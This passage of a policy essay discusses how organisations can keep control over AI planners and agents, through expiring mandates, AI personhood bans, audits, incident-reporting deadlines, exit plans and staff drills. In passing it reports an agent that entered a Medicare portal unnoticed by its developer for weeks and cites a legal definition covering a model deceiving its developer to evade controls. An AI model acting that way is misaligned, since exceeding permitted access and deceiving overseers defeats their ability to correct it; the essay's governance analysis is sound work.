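Governments have experience with authority that expires. Since 1977, Texas has set end dates for most of its state agencies, usually twelve years ahead, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. This was meant to stop agencies from outliving their usefulness, a problem fairly close to that of a forgotten goal. Most agencies survive their reviews, but each must justify its existence to people who didn't create it.

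An end date can also go wrong, as it did in Texas. In 2017, legislators used a bill that would have kept several agencies open, including the one that licenses doctors, as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The session ended before the bill passed, and the governor had to call another. As Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, a bad default strengthened whoever controlled the renewal. The fallback when the planner's mandate expires should therefore be tolerable, such as last year's plan with a person placing the orders.

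The right interval depends on how quickly staff leave. Suppose again that three people know the reasons for a goal and a quarter of the staff leave each year.

| Years until the mandate expires | Chance that all three have left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 44% |

A three-year mandate would usually come up for renewal while somebody still remembered why the association wanted it. The first board had scheduled a review after three years, but the date passed unnoticed because nothing happened that day. If the mandate had expired instead, the planner would have stopped ordering new work.

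Each mandate also needs a named holder, a deputy and a rule for when both posts are vacant. That rule could limit the planner to emergency repairs until the board appoints someone. Hu and Fangting imagined heirs for AI agents whose owners had died, but an organisation is more likely to lose its principal through a restructuring. A successor may sign the renewal without reading it, but asking her to name one alternative she considered would make that a little harder.

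Kolt discusses identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, and Tomašev and colleagues want every agent and every human participant to sign their messages cryptographically. An identifier attached to an agent's instructions would be more useful to the people who receive them if it also showed who last renewed the agent's mandate, what the mandate permits and when it ends. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already does something similar for payments, using signed mandates that authorise an agent to spend someone's money and can cap the possible loss. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't check whether the work was any good. A signature also can't show that the person who signed understood what she was renewing.

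### Keeping AI systems out of office

Several American states have passed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These three laws also deny personhood to animals or features of the natural world, which suggests that lawmakers were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers. Delaware already requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one to be.

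The strongest argument for these rules is that they keep companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who notes that a principal isn't liable when an agent goes beyond its authority. If the law treated AI systems as agents in the full sense, a company could try to deny liability for the worst things its system did. Bans on AI systems owning property address a different danger. A steward can save his fees until he is as rich as the landowner he works for, but an AI system that can't own anything can't do this in its own name.

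An AI system barred from holding formal authority in its own name might hold it in somebody else's. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let people set up a limited liability company that must follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this, and a legislature could close the gap. Even a perfect ban would not prevent ordinary reversals, because the AI system in them doesn't need a title. The Frankish mayors of the palace governed for decades without the crown. Andon Labs is the formal employer of the people Luna schedules, and every member of the housing board is human.

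### Who gets inspected

Most of the inspection that lawmakers and companies agreed on in 2026 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for external audits from 2028, and California's registry of auditors addresses who is fit to carry out such audits. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this.

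An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch events as they happen. After the break-in at Hugging Face, three outsiders had six days to reconstruct one week. If someone independent had been at OpenAI in May with access to what its teams knew, the right people might have learned about the message board sooner. That would depend on the evaluator's terms, because one who needs the company's permission to enter a meeting or to publish is in roughly the same position as Weber's badly informed parliament.

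Evaluators can also grow too close to the people they inspect. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and since 2002 American law has required the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. But when evaluators rotate, each new one arrives knowing less than the last, while the company and its AI systems keep their records. An inspectorate that rotates its staff therefore needs its own archive that the company being inspected cannot edit.

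The larger gap is that these inspectors test the model at its developer's laboratory, while a reversal of control happens at the customer. A model can pass every test and still end up running a customer's repairs, because that depends on which staff have left and what the remaining staff no longer know. The association's financial auditor is better placed to notice this. Auditors already consider whether an organisation can stay in business for the next year. Although no rule currently requires it, they could also check whether it could do so without its main AI system, and ask staff to explain a few old decisions.

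Incident reporting rules have the same gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours. Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. California's definition includes a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, if this points to a higher risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't include a board that approves everything put to it.

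Such deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, so they wouldn't have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI didn't know that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. They could shorten the delay afterwards. A reversal of control may involve no incident to report, so a rule against it would need other triggers. These might include the departure of the last employee who could do the work by hand, or a year in which people rejected fewer than one in a hundred of the AI's proposals, though a very good system would trigger the second one too.

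### Being able to do without it

The EU has gone furthest in making suppliers replaceable. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a customer leave a cloud service with at most two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The customer can take its data, but the provider can hold back its trade secrets. It is unclear whether what an AI planner has learned from five years of repairs counts as the customer's data or the provider's trade secret. For the housing association, that knowledge might be half the value.

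Banks and insurers in the EU face a stricter rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have documented and sufficiently tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Lawmakers were thinking of bankrupt suppliers and cyberattacks, but the rule is the closest current law comes to the replacement test, because it covers an organisation's practical ability to leave as well as its right to do so.

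Tomašev and colleagues propose that contracts for AI agents name a backup agent. If the first agent misses a deadline or fails a check, the job would pass to the backup automatically. Agents would save their work at intervals in a standard format so that another agent could resume it. The researchers also warn against relying on a small number of underlying models, since a backup built on the same model as the first agent may fail in the same way at the same time.

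A backup system strengthens the board against its vendor, but it doesn't help the board judge a plan. If the association replaced its planner with a competitor's over a weekend, the manager would approve the new proposals on Monday for the same reason as before. That would change only if the association had people who could still plan repairs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI systems should sometimes give people work that the systems could do more cheaply, so that people keep their skills. Junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their present ability, with less help from the AI as they improved.

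At the association, this could mean that people plan the repairs for two of the thirty-two blocks each year. Someone should draw the blocks by lot, or staff will end up with the easy ones. The board could also compare the results with the planner's.

Meeting this duty costs money. Suppose a surveyor costs £50,000 a year, does £30,000 worth of work that the association would otherwise pay for, and would save it £500,000 if it had to abandon the planner in a hurry. Keeping her costs a net £20,000 a year, which pays for itself if the chance of such an emergency is above 4 per cent a year. A board could honestly estimate the chance at 2 per cent and let her go. Competition would add to the pressure to cut her job, which is an argument for imposing the duty on everyone at once, as the EU did with its banks.

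A rule that the association must be able to stop using the planner is worth little unless the staff practice working without it. Netflix became known for a program that switched off its own servers at random, so that engineers would find out during working hours whether the service could keep running. The association could run a gentler test for two weeks each year, in which the planner would produce its plan as usual but nobody would see it until the staff had written their own.

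Such drills could also provide the missing evidence about the other rules. A group of housing associations could draw lots to decide which of them keep one-page records of their decisions and give their planners a three-year mandate. After four or five years, all of them would hold the same drill. Researchers could then compare how many bad jobs each staff caught, how many old decisions they could explain, and how long they took to produce a plan that a surveyor would accept.
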